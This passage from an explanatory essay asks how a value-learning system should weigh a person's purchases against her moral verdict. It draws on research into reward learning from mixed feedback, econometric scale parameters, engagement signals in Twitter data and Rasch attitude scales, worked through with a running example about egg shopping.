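Ghosal and colleagues mostly studied what happens when β is wrong for a single source. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested whether other sources can make up for the error, using a method that infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They simulated people who were far noisier than the method assumed. The true β was 0.01 for comparisons, where the method assumed 5, and 0.1 for demonstrations, where it assumed 10.

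The hope held for comparisons. In two grid worlds, the robot kept about 90% of its performance when it had all four kinds of feedback, against 79% and 25% when it had only comparisons. The hope failed for demonstrations, where performance fell to 38% and 50% of its normal level even with all four kinds. The robot had seen one demonstration and 384 other pieces of feedback. But a demonstration contains a choice at every step, and the method treated each step as nearly free of error, so one bad demonstration could outweigh the rest. The experiment also made the demonstration itself worse, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from that and how much came from the robot being too trusting. Nora's ten purchases could similarly outweigh her verdict.

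Other researchers have let β vary from person to person. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) includes a procedure for estimating the β of each person who gives feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes separate coefficients for each person as a common approach. But a person's reliability may not be a fixed trait. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how inconsistently people answered in two datasets of human feedback. Demographic and psychological characteristics were weak predictors of inconsistency, and in one dataset the topic accounted for more of the variation than the person did. If that holds generally, a β fitted to Nora's choices of coffee might not apply to her choices of eggs, let alone her moral judgments.

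Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each judgment. A language model estimates the probability that a judgment reflects a known cognitive bias, and the method lowers β smoothly as that probability rises. The Linda problem shows one such bias. People read about a politically active woman and rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although it can't be.

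The researchers trained a language model on artificial judgments that favored the biased answer three times out of four. With a fixed β, the trained model gave the right answer less than 2% of the time, with little difference between a β of 0.1 and a β of 1. This makes sense because a smaller β weakens the influence of the judgments but still leaves the biased answer in the majority. With a separate β for each judgment, the model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any training. The gain depended on how well the bias detector spotted each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds it spotted more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it could barely spot.

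A detector like this might give less weight to Nora's purchase if she misread the label, or to her verdict if she was trying to impress an interviewer. But Horter and colleagues could tune and test theirs because every question had a correct answer. They acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only for errors that psychologists have long documented. Neither preferring cheap eggs nor disapproving of them is such an error.

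### What two sources reveal about each other

Econometricians call β the scale parameter and have long known that a single set of choices does not reveal it. Nora buys cage eggs 80% of the time, so the log odds of her doing so are 1.39. In the model, these log odds equal β multiplied by the net advantage, in euros, of cage eggs over free-range eggs for her. If free-range eggs are worth an extra €1 to her, the net advantage is €1 and β is 1.39. If they are worth nothing extra, it is €2 and β is 0.69. If they are worth an extra €1.90, it is €0.10 and β is 13.9. All three fit her shopping equally well, because the data identify only the product of β and the net advantage.

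Varying the price would help. Nora's scores count euros one for one, so how sharply her choices respond to a price change would reveal β. This works only because the analyst has fixed how much a euro matters. An analyst who also wants to estimate her taste for money can again recover only the product of that taste and β.

AI researchers have run into the same limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that β can't be estimated without a calibration reward function. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates rewards and reliability together, but has to fix one term of the reliability formula in advance because the two would otherwise be indistinguishable.

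A second source helps if both sources reflect the same tastes. Suppose an extra euro on the price lowers the log odds of choosing free-range eggs by 0.5 in the shop and by 1 in a survey, while better conditions for the hens raise them by 0.75 in the shop and by 1.5 in the survey. Both effects are twice as large in the survey, so the survey's scale is twice the shop's. The analyst needs this ratio to apply the six-to-one threshold. Dividing the effect of better conditions by the effect of price cancels the scale and gives a value of €1.50 for better conditions in both sources. If one effect had doubled and the other tripled, the trade-offs would differ and no single ratio would fit, so analysts test for shared tastes before relying on a single ratio.

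Morikawa and colleagues used this method in their railway study. They fixed the scale of actual trips at 1 and estimated the scale of survey answers, where a lower scale means more noise. The estimate was 1.33, so the answers seemed slightly less noisy than the trips, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant.

The sources differed more on the value of time. Actual trips implied that business travelers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the main part of the journey. The survey implied 400 yen, and the combined model implied 560. All three estimates are imprecise because the effect of travel time could have been zero in each model. The combined figure is much closer to the survey's, which shows how much the result can depend on the source with more information about a trade-off.

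Morikawa and colleagues also gave each source its own baseline preference for rail and for bus, because the baselines differed significantly. They used the baselines from actual trips when they forecast. A scale parameter could not have corrected a general lean toward one option, because it stretches or shrinks every preference in a source.

In *A Unified Mixed Logit Framework for Modeling Revealed and Stated Preferences*, Bhat and Castelar argue that theory gives no reason to expect hypothetical choices to be more or less noisy than real ones. They studied 136 people who crossed the San Francisco Bay bridges and who said what they would do in up to eight hypothetical situations, such as a higher toll. In a simple model, real and hypothetical choices were about equally noisy. Once the model allowed people to differ in their tastes, hypothetical choices looked much less noisy than real ones,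 because the simple model had counted stable differences between people as random error. Bhat and Castelar suspect that earlier studies found hypothetical choices noisier for the same reason.

Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, criticize a popular shortcut that estimates the ratio as if repeated answers from one person came from different people. They replaced it with a richer model of how Australian commuters choose between cars and public transport. Stated choices of car had an estimated scale of 2.96 relative to real choices, but the estimate was so uncertain that they saw no serious difference in scale between the sources.

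Estimates of relative noise thus depend on what else is in the model. Still, 1.33 and 2.96 are both well below six, so if Nora's verdict were as reliable, relative to her purchases, as these travelers' answers were, her purchases would outweigh it. But the travelers were predicting their behavior rather than judging it, as Nora was.

### Choices against written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two sources as ways of telling an AI model what someone wants. In the experiment, 267 Americans each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Their bonuses could depend on the lotteries the agents picked, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Later they chose between 13 new pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, tried to predict the new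 choices from the old ones, and another copy tried to do so from the instructions.

The copy given past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, and the copy given the instructions predicted 71%. A copy given no information about the person predicted 65%, so the instructions added six points and the choices added nine. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they weren't choices that almost everybody would make the same way.

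Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to how hard it is to put preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing a person's 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%, which was not statistically different from using the choices directly. Text could evidently carry the information, but people often left it out of their own instructions, which averaged 239 characters against Claude's 1,546. The gap was widest for people whose choices most often violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk, perhaps because their preferences have more parts to describe.

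The averages don't show how much participants differed. Past choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor judges of which worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

An AI model that sees both sources also weighs them, even if nobody has chosen a β. When past choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. Given Nora's receipts and her opinions, the two models might choose different eggs.

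The test measured how well each agent predicted further choices of the same kind, so it doesn't show that choices are the better guide to values. When a person makes the same error regularly, an agent that has seen it before scores better. An agent that knows only Nora's receipts and predicts cage eggs every week will be right about 80% of the time, while one that knows only her verdict and predicts free-range eggs will be right about 20% of the time. These figures will be the same whether she cares little about hens or cares a lot and shops from habit. If the test were to predict what she will say about cage eggs next month, her verdict would probably be the better guide.

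This may not matter much for lotteries, since people's choices and their considered preferences are probably close. Ellis and Huang themselves point to cases where the two may differ, such as when people want to look good or act on impulse, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

### Calibration without a known goal

Ghosal and colleagues could calibrate β because they knew what their participants were trying to do. The screen showed participants the value of each tile color. They say the method assumes that one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head, and they leave open how to estimate β without doing so.

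Nobody can look up Nora's true concern for hens in this way. An experimenter could pay her €3 for every free-range box she brings back and count her mistakes, which would show how well she reads labels and does sums. But the €3 would benefit her rather than a hen. If her purchases depart from her values because she finds it hard to spend money on animals she will never see, the experiment would remove the error it was meant to measure.

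An observer also can't determine how reliable her verdict is by asking for it repeatedly. If she calls the purchase wrong every time, a model that equates consistency with reliability will give her answers a high β, but someone who condemns cage eggs to win approval would be just as consistent.

The remaining option is to assume what her true values are and fit the coefficients to that assumption, but the observer then ends up with whichever values they assumed. If they assume high concern, most of her purchases look like mistakes and the best-fitting β for them is zero. That leaves only her verdict, which favors high concern. If they assume low concern, the best-fitting β is 1.39 for her purchases and zero for her verdict, which now looks like a mistake, and the probability of high concern falls to 0.02%.

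## Combining the sources and allowing for shared errors

The calculations so far have counted Nora's ten purchases and her verdict as eleven separate pieces of evidence. This is the usual way to combine sources. Jeon and colleagues work out a likelihood for each act or statement and multiply the likelihoods together:

P(all the evidence | values) = P(evidence 1 | values) × P(evidence 2 | values) × … × P(evidence n | values).

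This product can include any evidence that has a likelihood. A robot could learn from demonstrations during training, from corrections once it is at work, and later from someone switching it off. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum we used for Nora.

### When ten purchases are one decision

The product rule assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know a person's values, one piece of evidence doesn't help us predict another. Purchases and verdicts should still be correlated across the population, because both depend on how much people care about hens. But among shoppers who care equally about hens, those who bought cage eggs last week must be no more likely than the rest to buy them this week.

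For groceries that is probably false. Suppose Nora once weighed up the two boxes, chose cage eggs, and has followed that habit ever since, apart from two trips when she happened to pick up the other box. Her ten purchases then reflect one decision. With both coefficients at 1,

log odds of high concern = 1 (verdict) − 1 (one decision for cage eggs) = 0,

and the probability of high concern returns from 0.7% to 50%. The two free-range boxes drop out of the sum because a lapse from the habit is equally likely whatever she values. If she has reconsidered the habit once and kept it, there are two decisions and the probability is 27%. If the habit never had anything to do with her values, her purchases count for nothing, and the verdict alone gives 73%.

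An observer can also double-count what people say. If Nora tells ten friends that cage eggs are wrong, and the observer treats this as ten verdicts against ten separate purchases, the log odds are 10 − 6 = 4 and high concern looks 98% likely, even though she has expressed only one opinion. The econometric shortcut that Hensher and colleagues criticized double-counts travelers' repeated answers in the same way.

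The same error can also affect both what people say and what they buy. Suppose a shopper buys cage eggs and sees nothing wrong with it. If her purchase and her opinion are independent evidence, there is only a 12% chance that she has high concern for hens. But if she believes that caged hens are comfortable, that belief could explain both, even if she would pay a lot to spare a hen from suffering. Collecting several kinds of evidence protects against errors specific to each kind, but it does little about an error that affects them all.

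There is a version of the product rule that always holds:

P(purchase and verdict | values) = P(purchase | values) × P(verdict | purchase, values).

The analyst then has to specify how the verdict depends on the purchase. For example, people who have just bought cage eggs may be reluctant to condemn themselves. Suppose that after buying them, 50% of shoppers with high concern and 10% of those with low concern call the purchase wrong. Nora's verdict now favors high concern by 5 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under the independent model. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody can sort shoppers by their true concern.

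### Twitter's hidden variable

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) faced this problem when they used data from millions of Twitter users to study which of the site's automated notifications people valued. Recommendation systems usually predict engagement, such as clicks and replies, and add up the different kinds using weights someone has chosen. But people also reply because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch videos they would rather not have watched.

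The researchers treated the value of each notification as a hidden variable, either present or absent, that influences what the user does. They represented the dependencies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. For instance, an arrow from opening a notification to replying means that the chance of a reply depends directly on whether the user opened it. The analyst includes the dependencies they think are important and treats the others as absent.

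A hidden variable needs something to tie it to the data. Milli and colleagues used an anchor, an observation whose relation to the hidden value is fixed by assumption. Twitter users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on one they value:

P(value | "See less often") = 0.

Suppose, for example, that half of all notifications have value and that users press the button on 1% of all notifications. Every press must fall on the worthless half, so users press it on 2% of worthless notifications. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to. If replying has no effect of its own on pressing, then 10% of those notifications must be worthless, because 0.2% is a tenth of 2%, and the other 90% have value.

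The general proof works the same way. For each pattern of behavior, the analyst can observe how often it occurs with a button press and how often without one. These two frequencies give two equations, whose unknowns are how often the pattern occurs with valued notifications and how often with worthless ones. If users press the button at different rates on valued and worthless notifications, and the analyst knows those rates, the equations have exactly one solution.

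To get the rates, Milli and colleagues also assumed that no other behavior depends on the button, since pressing it is usually the last thing a user does. They assumed that a press is equally strong evidence whether or not the user opened the notification first, and that half of all notifications have value. To find how often people click on and open notifications with and without value, they compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones had value.

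They fitted three networks to three days of data. This table gives the probability that a notification has value if the user took the action in the left-hand column. The starting probability is 0.5, so a lower figure is evidence that the notification has no value.

| Behavior | All behaviors independent given value | Required steps added | Clicking and opening also affect "See less often" |
|---|---|---|---|
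| Turning notifications off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favoriting | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The independent network fails badly. The 0 it shows for clicking was originally −1.194, which can't be a probability, and the researchers replaced every negative result with 0. With the made-up numbers, if users pressed the button on more than 2% of the notifications they clicked, the network would calculate that more than 100% of those notifications were worthless. A result of −1.194 implies that users pressed the button about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general. People were apparently clicking to see what a notification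 was and then deciding they wanted fewer like it.

The intermediate network includes the steps that Twitter requires, such as opening a notification before replying to it. Most behaviors still count against value in this network. The full network adds arrows from clicking and opening to the button, because people often look before they judge. With these arrows, clicking counts in favor of value. The researchers used the same three days of data throughout and changed only their model of how the behaviors depend on one another.

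The full network can also handle combinations of behaviors that a fixed weight for each behavior can't. If a user opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, value was 91% likely. If they clicked the notification from inside the app and then spent a long time there, value was only 64% likely, presumably because they were already using Twitter.

However, the 0.652 for clicking is less secure than it looks. In the full network, the relation between clicking and value depends mostly on the comparison with random notifications and little on the button. Clicking counts as evidence of value if people clicked more often on the notifications the algorithm chose than on random ones. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm built to attract clicks could produce this difference without providing more value.

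The researchers also had no independent measure of value to check the results against. They judged the networks by whether the results were plausible, expecting, for example, favoriting to be stronger evidence than clicking. This check was reasonable and exposed a mistake, but they revised the network when its results looked wrong, so the plausibility of the final version is weak confirmation. They suggest comparing the measure with surveys of what users value, and tracking whether more people complain or leave once Twitter uses it, but they don't report doing either.

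### The anchor gives "value" its meaning

Milli and colleagues state that the designer decides what "value" means by choosing the anchor and the network. With "See less often" as the anchor, a worthless notification is the kind that people ask to see less of. A notification that makes someone angry for an hour could still count as valuable if angry people rarely press the button. They considered favoriting as an anchor for the presence of value, but people also favorite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. If a designer asked users a month later what they were glad to have seen, and used their answers as the anchor, the same clicks would yield a different variable.

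For Nora, the choice of anchor would settle the question. If the observer assumes that nobody with low concern calls cage eggs wrong, then Nora must have high concern, and her purchases only help to show how often concerned people buy cage eggs. If the observer instead assumes that nobody with high concern buys cage eggs eight times in ten, then she must have low concern, and her verdict only helps to show how often unconcerned people condemn them. An anchor works well when people agree about what one piece of evidence means and want help interpreting the rest. In Nora's case, people disagree about what her verdict means and about what her purchases mean.

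### Joint learning in experiments

AI researchers have combined sources mainly to learn reward functions faster and more accurately. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They tested each type in ten simulated tasks, including walking, driving and moving an object with a robot arm. For each type, they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, fitted a reward function, and trained a program to score well on it.

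Comparisons, which most AI developers rely on, did no better overall than the alternatives. Scores and comparisons for groups of situations generally worked best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. To combine the types, the researchers averaged the six learned reward functions, with and without giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. The average matched the best single type in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combining only some of the types sometimes worked better than combining all six.

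Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward function could correlate poorly with the true one and still produce good behavior. In a task with a humanoid body, learning from demonstrations led to near-expert performance despite a poor correlation. In other cases, the correlation was high but the behavior was disappointing. A robot's good performance is therefore not enough to show that it has learned what a person values.

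Averaging reward functions inferred separately from each source isn't joint inference, because no source influences what is inferred from the others. The separate reward functions may also be on different scales. Baur and colleagues avoid these problems by using a single probability distribution over reward functions, which all four of their feedback types update through their own likelihoods. They say this removes the need to decide by hand how much each type should count. The method has no separate weights, but someone still has to supply or estimate each type's noise, and those noise settings have much the same effect as weights.

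On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is roughly optimal, joint inference scored 100 and 95 in two grid worlds, while averaging separate reward functions scored 55 and 47. Joint inference also did about as well as a more exact method of Bayesian inference, in around a thirtieth of the time.

It's less clear how much the variety of feedback contributed, because in the main experiment combining all four types also meant having more feedback. The grid worlds had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, so a program that learned only from comparisons had 64 pieces of evidence, while one that used all four types had 385. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every combination had the same total amount of feedback.

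| Task | Best single type | All four | Best single type, equal totals | Best pair, equal totals | All four, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 76 | 46 |
| Lunar lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

When the total amount of feedback was equal, all four types together were no better than the best single type in any of these tasks. Demonstrations with ratings did very well in two of the grids, so some types complement each other. But the standard errors reach about 12 points, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. In two other tasks, nearly every combination scored close to 100. The results support using several types when extra feedback is easy to collect, and a well-chosen pair when collecting more is difficult.

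### Corrections with an explanation

In the experiments closest to combining Nora's words with her conduct, people correct a robot and say why. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who nudge the steering wheel of a partly self-driving car. A nudge away from a traffic cone also changes the car's position in its lane and its distance from a puddle, so the nudge alone doesn't show which of these the driver cares about. Adding "Stay away from the cones" makes this clearer but doesn't specify how far away to stay.

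A language model first picks out the features that the sentence concerns, and the system holds the weights of the other features nearly fixed. The language model then suggests how much each relevant weight should change and how confident it is. For each feature, the system calculates

change in weight = (σ² × effect of the nudge + suggested change) ÷ (Λ × σ² + 1).

Here σ² is large when the language model's suggestion is uncertain, and Λ is large when the system strongly resists changes to the weight. Suppose Λ is 1, the nudge alone would change the weight by 0.5, and the language model suggests a change of 2. If σ² is 0.1, the weight changes by 1.86, close to the suggestion. If σ² is 10, it changes by 0.64, close to the effect of the nudge.

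The method starts from the general product rule, in which the likelihood of the sentence depends on the nudge. The language model therefore receives the nudge's effect as input before it interprets the sentence. This lets it work out what "Stay away!" refers to, and it correctly interpreted one participant's "coin" as "cone". But the formula adds the nudge and the language model's suggestion as if their errors were independent, so a clumsy nudge could mislead the system twice, once directly and once through the model's interpretation. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the suggestions are unbiased and the confidence figures meaningful, and they leave a formal test of these assumptions to future work.

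On a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, adding language to nudges cut the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.08. However, a version that used the nudge only to help interpret the sentence did about as well as the full method. On a simulated robot arm task, its error was 0.043, compared with 0.044 for the full method and 0.102 for nudges alone. The simulated people's sentences matched the robot's features neatly, so the nudges could add little further information.

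Real people gave less tidy instructions. Some of the 15 non-experts who taught the car in a driving simulator said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature. With these participants, the full method had a lower error than the language version (p = 0.015) or nudges alone (p = 0.040). They also preferred it to both and found it easier to understand than nudges alone, though not significantly easier to use. In a pilot study with 12 expert users of a robot arm, the full method and the language version again did about equally well.

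Before each session, the researchers showed participants the behavior they were supposed to teach. This let the researchers measure the error, but it also meant that participants' words and nudges served the same goal, even when one driver said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle. In the simulations by Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues, all the feedback came from one reward function, so the sources could disagree only because of noise or imperfect demonstrations. None of these experiments included a moral verdict. The Twitter users had no assigned goal, and some may well have disapproved of what they clicked on, but the model used a single hidden variable for both what they approved of and what they wanted. Joint learning has therefore worked mainly where there was one set of values to find. No one has yet tested how it would treat a person who sincerely condemns what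 she prefers to do.

### Choosing which evidence to request

An observer with one method for all kinds of evidence can also decide which kind to ask for next. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the kind with the highest expected information gain, which is the observer's current uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after the answer.

Suppose an observer is evenly divided between high and low concern. Settling the question would provide one bit of information. One more purchase at the usual prices, with β at 1, provides 0.16 bits on average. A verdict with a β of 3 provides 0.72 bits, so the observer should ask Nora for a verdict. If the observer can only watch her shop, the expected gain depends on the prices. If the two boxes cost the same, most shoppers would buy free-range whether their concern was high or low, and the expected gain falls to 0.07 bits. The observer can also subtract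 a penalty from each gain, such as one for the time Nora takes to answer.

These figures also depend on conditional independence. If Nora buys from habit, the observer can already predict her next purchase from the last ten, so that purchase adds almost no information about her values. An observer who ignored the habit would keep watching her shop and grow more confident without good reason. A wrong assumption about shared errors, like a wrong β, can affect both what the observer asks and how they interpret the answer.

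Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grid worlds, using a closely related rule: choose the type of feedback expected to rule out the most reward functions. Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Some earlier researchers had already chosen this order by hand. With both available, the robot did better than with demonstrations alone and learned faster than with comparisons alone. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that noisy demonstrations could be a poor place to start.

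*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies a teacher who knows the reward function and chooses the evidence that will convey it to a learner most efficiently. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations rule out the most reward functions, because each demonstration shows that one route is better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out the most, because they can also rank two bad routes against each other, while a demonstration can show only that the best route beats the rest.

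The paper also proves that unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough. For example, when free-range eggs cost €2 more, the shopper who never makes mistakes will buy the cheaper eggs whether free-range is worth an extra €1.90 to them or nothing extra. More trips at those prices can't distinguish the two cases, but one trip at a €1 difference can. The paper's method therefore first chooses environments that reveal different things about the reward function, then chooses feedback within them.

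The researchers tested it on 50 layouts of a simple grid and 50 of a grid with lava, keeping ten of each for the final test. The learner performed perfectly in the new simple grids and almost perfectly in the new lava grids. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to worse results in both. Random comparisons were particularly unhelpful in the lava grids because two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in how much lava they touch. Emergency stops were more helpful because they tended to happen just before the robot entered the lava.

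Random choice is a weak baseline, and the teacher never makes a mistake. More importantly for Nora, the teacher already knows the values being taught. The method could help someone who is clear about their values explain them to a machine, but it can't help an observer who is still trying to discover them.

### The kind of feedback as evidence

When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice may itself be informative. Jeon and colleagues call it a meta-choice and model it with the same formula:

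P(kind of feedback) = exp(β₀ × its expected score) ÷ the sum of exp(β₀ × expected score) over all the kinds available.

The expected score is taken over the courses of events that a given kind of feedback would bring about, and β₀ describes how reliably people choose the right kind of feedback.

Suppose a robot is about to drive into lava, and a person can either switch it off or push it onto a detour across a lawn. The robot doesn't know whether the person minds tracks on the grass. Standing still scores 0. The detour scores +2 if they don't mind and −2 if they do. The person switches the robot off. If the robot considers only the choice between switching it off and doing nothing, it learns nothing about the lawn, because anyone would stop a robot from driving into lava. If it also considers that the person could have pushed it onto the grass, then at β₀ = 1 it becomes 88% sure that they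 mind the tracks.

This inference can easily go wrong. The person may have pressed the button because it was closer, or may not have known that the robot would respond to a push. In either case the robot has the wrong choice set and will mistake convenience for a preference about the lawn.

Nora can also choose how to object to cage eggs. She could stop buying them, support a ban or say that they are wrong. If an interviewer asks for her opinion, her answer isn't a meta-choice, since she didn't decide to bring it up. If she raises the subject herself, at some risk of annoying her friends, that may be further evidence of concern. Treating her decision to speak instead of switching eggs as evidence of low concern would count the same fact twice, because her purchases already show that she hasn't switched. It would also compare two very different ways of objecting, since speaking costs her almost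 nothing and switching costs €2 a box.

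## When a gap between word and deed reflects cost

If condemning cage eggs costs Nora almost nothing and avoiding them costs €2 a box, a modest concern for hens could lead her to condemn them but still buy them. She needn't be lying, forgetful or weak-willed. Many conflicts between what people do and what they judge right might therefore be only apparent.

Campbell's idea is that one attitude can have easier and harder expressions. Kaiser and Wilson give the example of someone who wants to protect the environment. That person might say that humans cause climate change, might recycle cardboard and might give up meat. Each step is harder than the last, and the number a person takes indicates how strong the attitude is. A step can be hard because it takes money, time or effort, or because it breaks a social norm. LaPiere's hotels fit the pattern, since turning a couple away is more awkward at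 the front desk than by letter.

Campbell paired the proposal with Louis Guttman's model of measurement, which works like a mathematics test, where a pupil who can integrate can also multiply and add. Likewise, anyone who expresses an attitude in a hard way should also express it in all the easier ways. By this standard Nora is consistent. A shopper would be inconsistent if they paid €2 extra to avoid cage eggs but wouldn't say there is anything wrong with them.

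### The Rasch model

Real people break Guttman's rule now and then, so Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with the Rasch model, which psychologists also use to score ability tests. They call the result the Campbell paradigm. Henn, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Spillover in Sustainable Consumer Behavior*, write it as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = strength of the attitude − cost of the expression,

where p is the probability that a person gives the expression and ln is the natural logarithm. When strength and cost are equal, p is 50%.

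This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options. The two formulas are identical at β = 1 if expressing the attitude scores its strength minus the cost, and not expressing it scores zero. Nora faces different choice sets, because expressing her attitude costs her €2 at the shelf and far less in conversation. β is the same in both, so the gap between her words and her purchases can arise even if she shops carefully and speaks sincerely.

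However, this translation assumes that Nora's attitude influences her statement as strongly as her purchase. Buying the free-range box gets her eggs that are worth €1 or €3 more to her, while talking gets her no eggs. For Jeon and colleagues' recipe to give the same result, her statement would have to stand for getting free-range eggs at a steep discount. People may well want to express what they care about, whether or not it changes anything, but that is a psychological claim that doesn't follow from the choice formula.

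### Nora's words at 20 cents

Suppose that calling cage eggs wrong costs Nora the equivalent of €0.20, perhaps in a moment's awkwardness. At β = 1,

P(says it | high) = exp(3 − 0.2) ÷ (exp(3 − 0.2) + 1) = 0.94.

P(says it | low) = exp(1 − 0.2) ÷ (exp(1 − 0.2) + 1) = 0.69.

Her statement multiplies the odds of high concern by 0.94 ÷ 0.69, or 1.37. An observer who began with even odds is now only 58% sure of high concern, compared with 73% when the model gave her words the same €2 cost as her purchase. If her statement and a single purchase are independent given her concern, shoppers like her should divide as follows:

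| What the shopper says and buys | High concern | Low concern |
|---|---|---|
| Condemns cage eggs, buys free-range | 69% | 19% |
| Condemns cage eggs, buys cage | 25% | 50% |
| Doesn't condemn cage eggs, buys free-range | 4% | 8% |
| Doesn't condemn cage eggs, buys cage | 2% | 23% |

Condemning cage eggs and buying them anyway is the most common pattern among shoppers with low concern. Explaining the gap by cost therefore resolves the conflict in favor of Nora's purchases, which suggest low concern. The probability that her concern is high is 0.3% if her ten trips are separate pieces of evidence and 33% if they reflect a single decision.

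If she had refused to condemn cage eggs, that would have been twice as strong as evidence of low concern as buying them once. 6% of high-concern shoppers would refuse, compared with 31% of low-concern shoppers, so a refusal favors low concern by 5.4 to 1.

Statements that are easy to make can also help distinguish people who care a little from people who don't care at all. A shopper who places no extra value on free-range eggs would call cage eggs wrong 45% of the time and buy free-range 12% of the time. A shopper with low concern would call cage eggs wrong 69% of the time and buy free-range 27% of the time. These two shoppers differ more in what they say than in what they buy, whereas shoppers with low and high concern differ more in what they buy.

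The 20-cent cost is an assumption, and the true cost could be negative if condemning cage eggs wins approval. At a cost of −€2, 99% of high-concern shoppers and 95% of low-concern shoppers would condemn cage eggs, so an observer would learn almost nothing from the statement.

### Do words and deeds belong on one scale?

If cost explains the gaps between word and deed, most of them should involve people doing what they condemn. With equal numbers of high- and low-concern shoppers, the table implies that about six times as many people buy cage eggs despite condemning them as avoid them without condemning them.

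Survey data show an even stronger asymmetry. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions* (Urban and Kaiser, 2022) draws on interviews with 27,998 people. Depending on the country, between 37% and 65% said they would pay a little more for environmentally friendly products but had not bought any with an environmental label in the past month. Only 0.2% to 2.4% had bought such products while saying they wouldn't pay more. Campbell's proposal predicts this pattern, but the interview may have exaggerated it, because people who say they bought something for environmental reasons would sound odd if they also denied being willing to pay more for it.

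A more demanding test is whether statements and acts measure the same attitude. Kaiser, Merten and Wetzel (*How do we know we are measuring environmental attitude?*, 2018) used questionnaires from 787 adults in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Fifty questions were about what people had done, such as reusing shopping bags, and 48 about their views of the same activities. All 98 fitted a single Rasch scale by the usual standard, which allows answers to vary up to 20% more than the model predicts. Scores based only on acts correlated at 0.65 with scores based only on statements, or 0.83 after correction for measurement error.

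Kaiser and colleagues conclude that both kinds of question measure one attitude. The corrected correlation between the two scores is high, at 0.83, but this means they share only about 69% of their variation. When the researchers split the questions into two halves that each mixed acts and statements, the corrected correlation was 0.94. So the statements probably measure something that the acts don't, or the reverse.

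Few of the statements resembled Nora's verdict, either, since only a quarter were about whether an activity was good or appropriate. The rest were about how easy it was, whether the person intended to do it, and what other people expected. Kaiser and Wilson report that an earlier study also placed health-related statements and self-reported acts on one dimension, but valuing one's own health isn't a moral verdict in Nora's sense.

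The 1984 US presidential election shows how a single scale can predict behavior well and still describe people's attitudes badly. Kaiser and Wilson used data from 2,257 respondents, who had given 44 reactions to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale before the vote, including judgments and feelings. A single scale from support for Mondale to support for Reagan fitted acceptably. For each reaction, the variation in answers was within about 26% of what the model predicted.

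Two separate attitudes, one toward each candidate, fitted the data considerably better than a single attitude. They correlated at only −0.44, so liking Reagan did not imply an equal dislike of Mondale. But the second attitude barely improved the predictions. The chance of correctly identifying a Reagan voter was 58% with no information about attitudes, 87% with one attitude, and 88% with two.

An observer could make the same mistake with Nora. A single measure of her "attitude to cage eggs" might predict her shopping just as accurately as separate measures of her concern for hens and her reluctance to spend money. But the observer would need the separate measures to tell whether she cares little about hens or is just careful with money.

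### Circularity and self-reports

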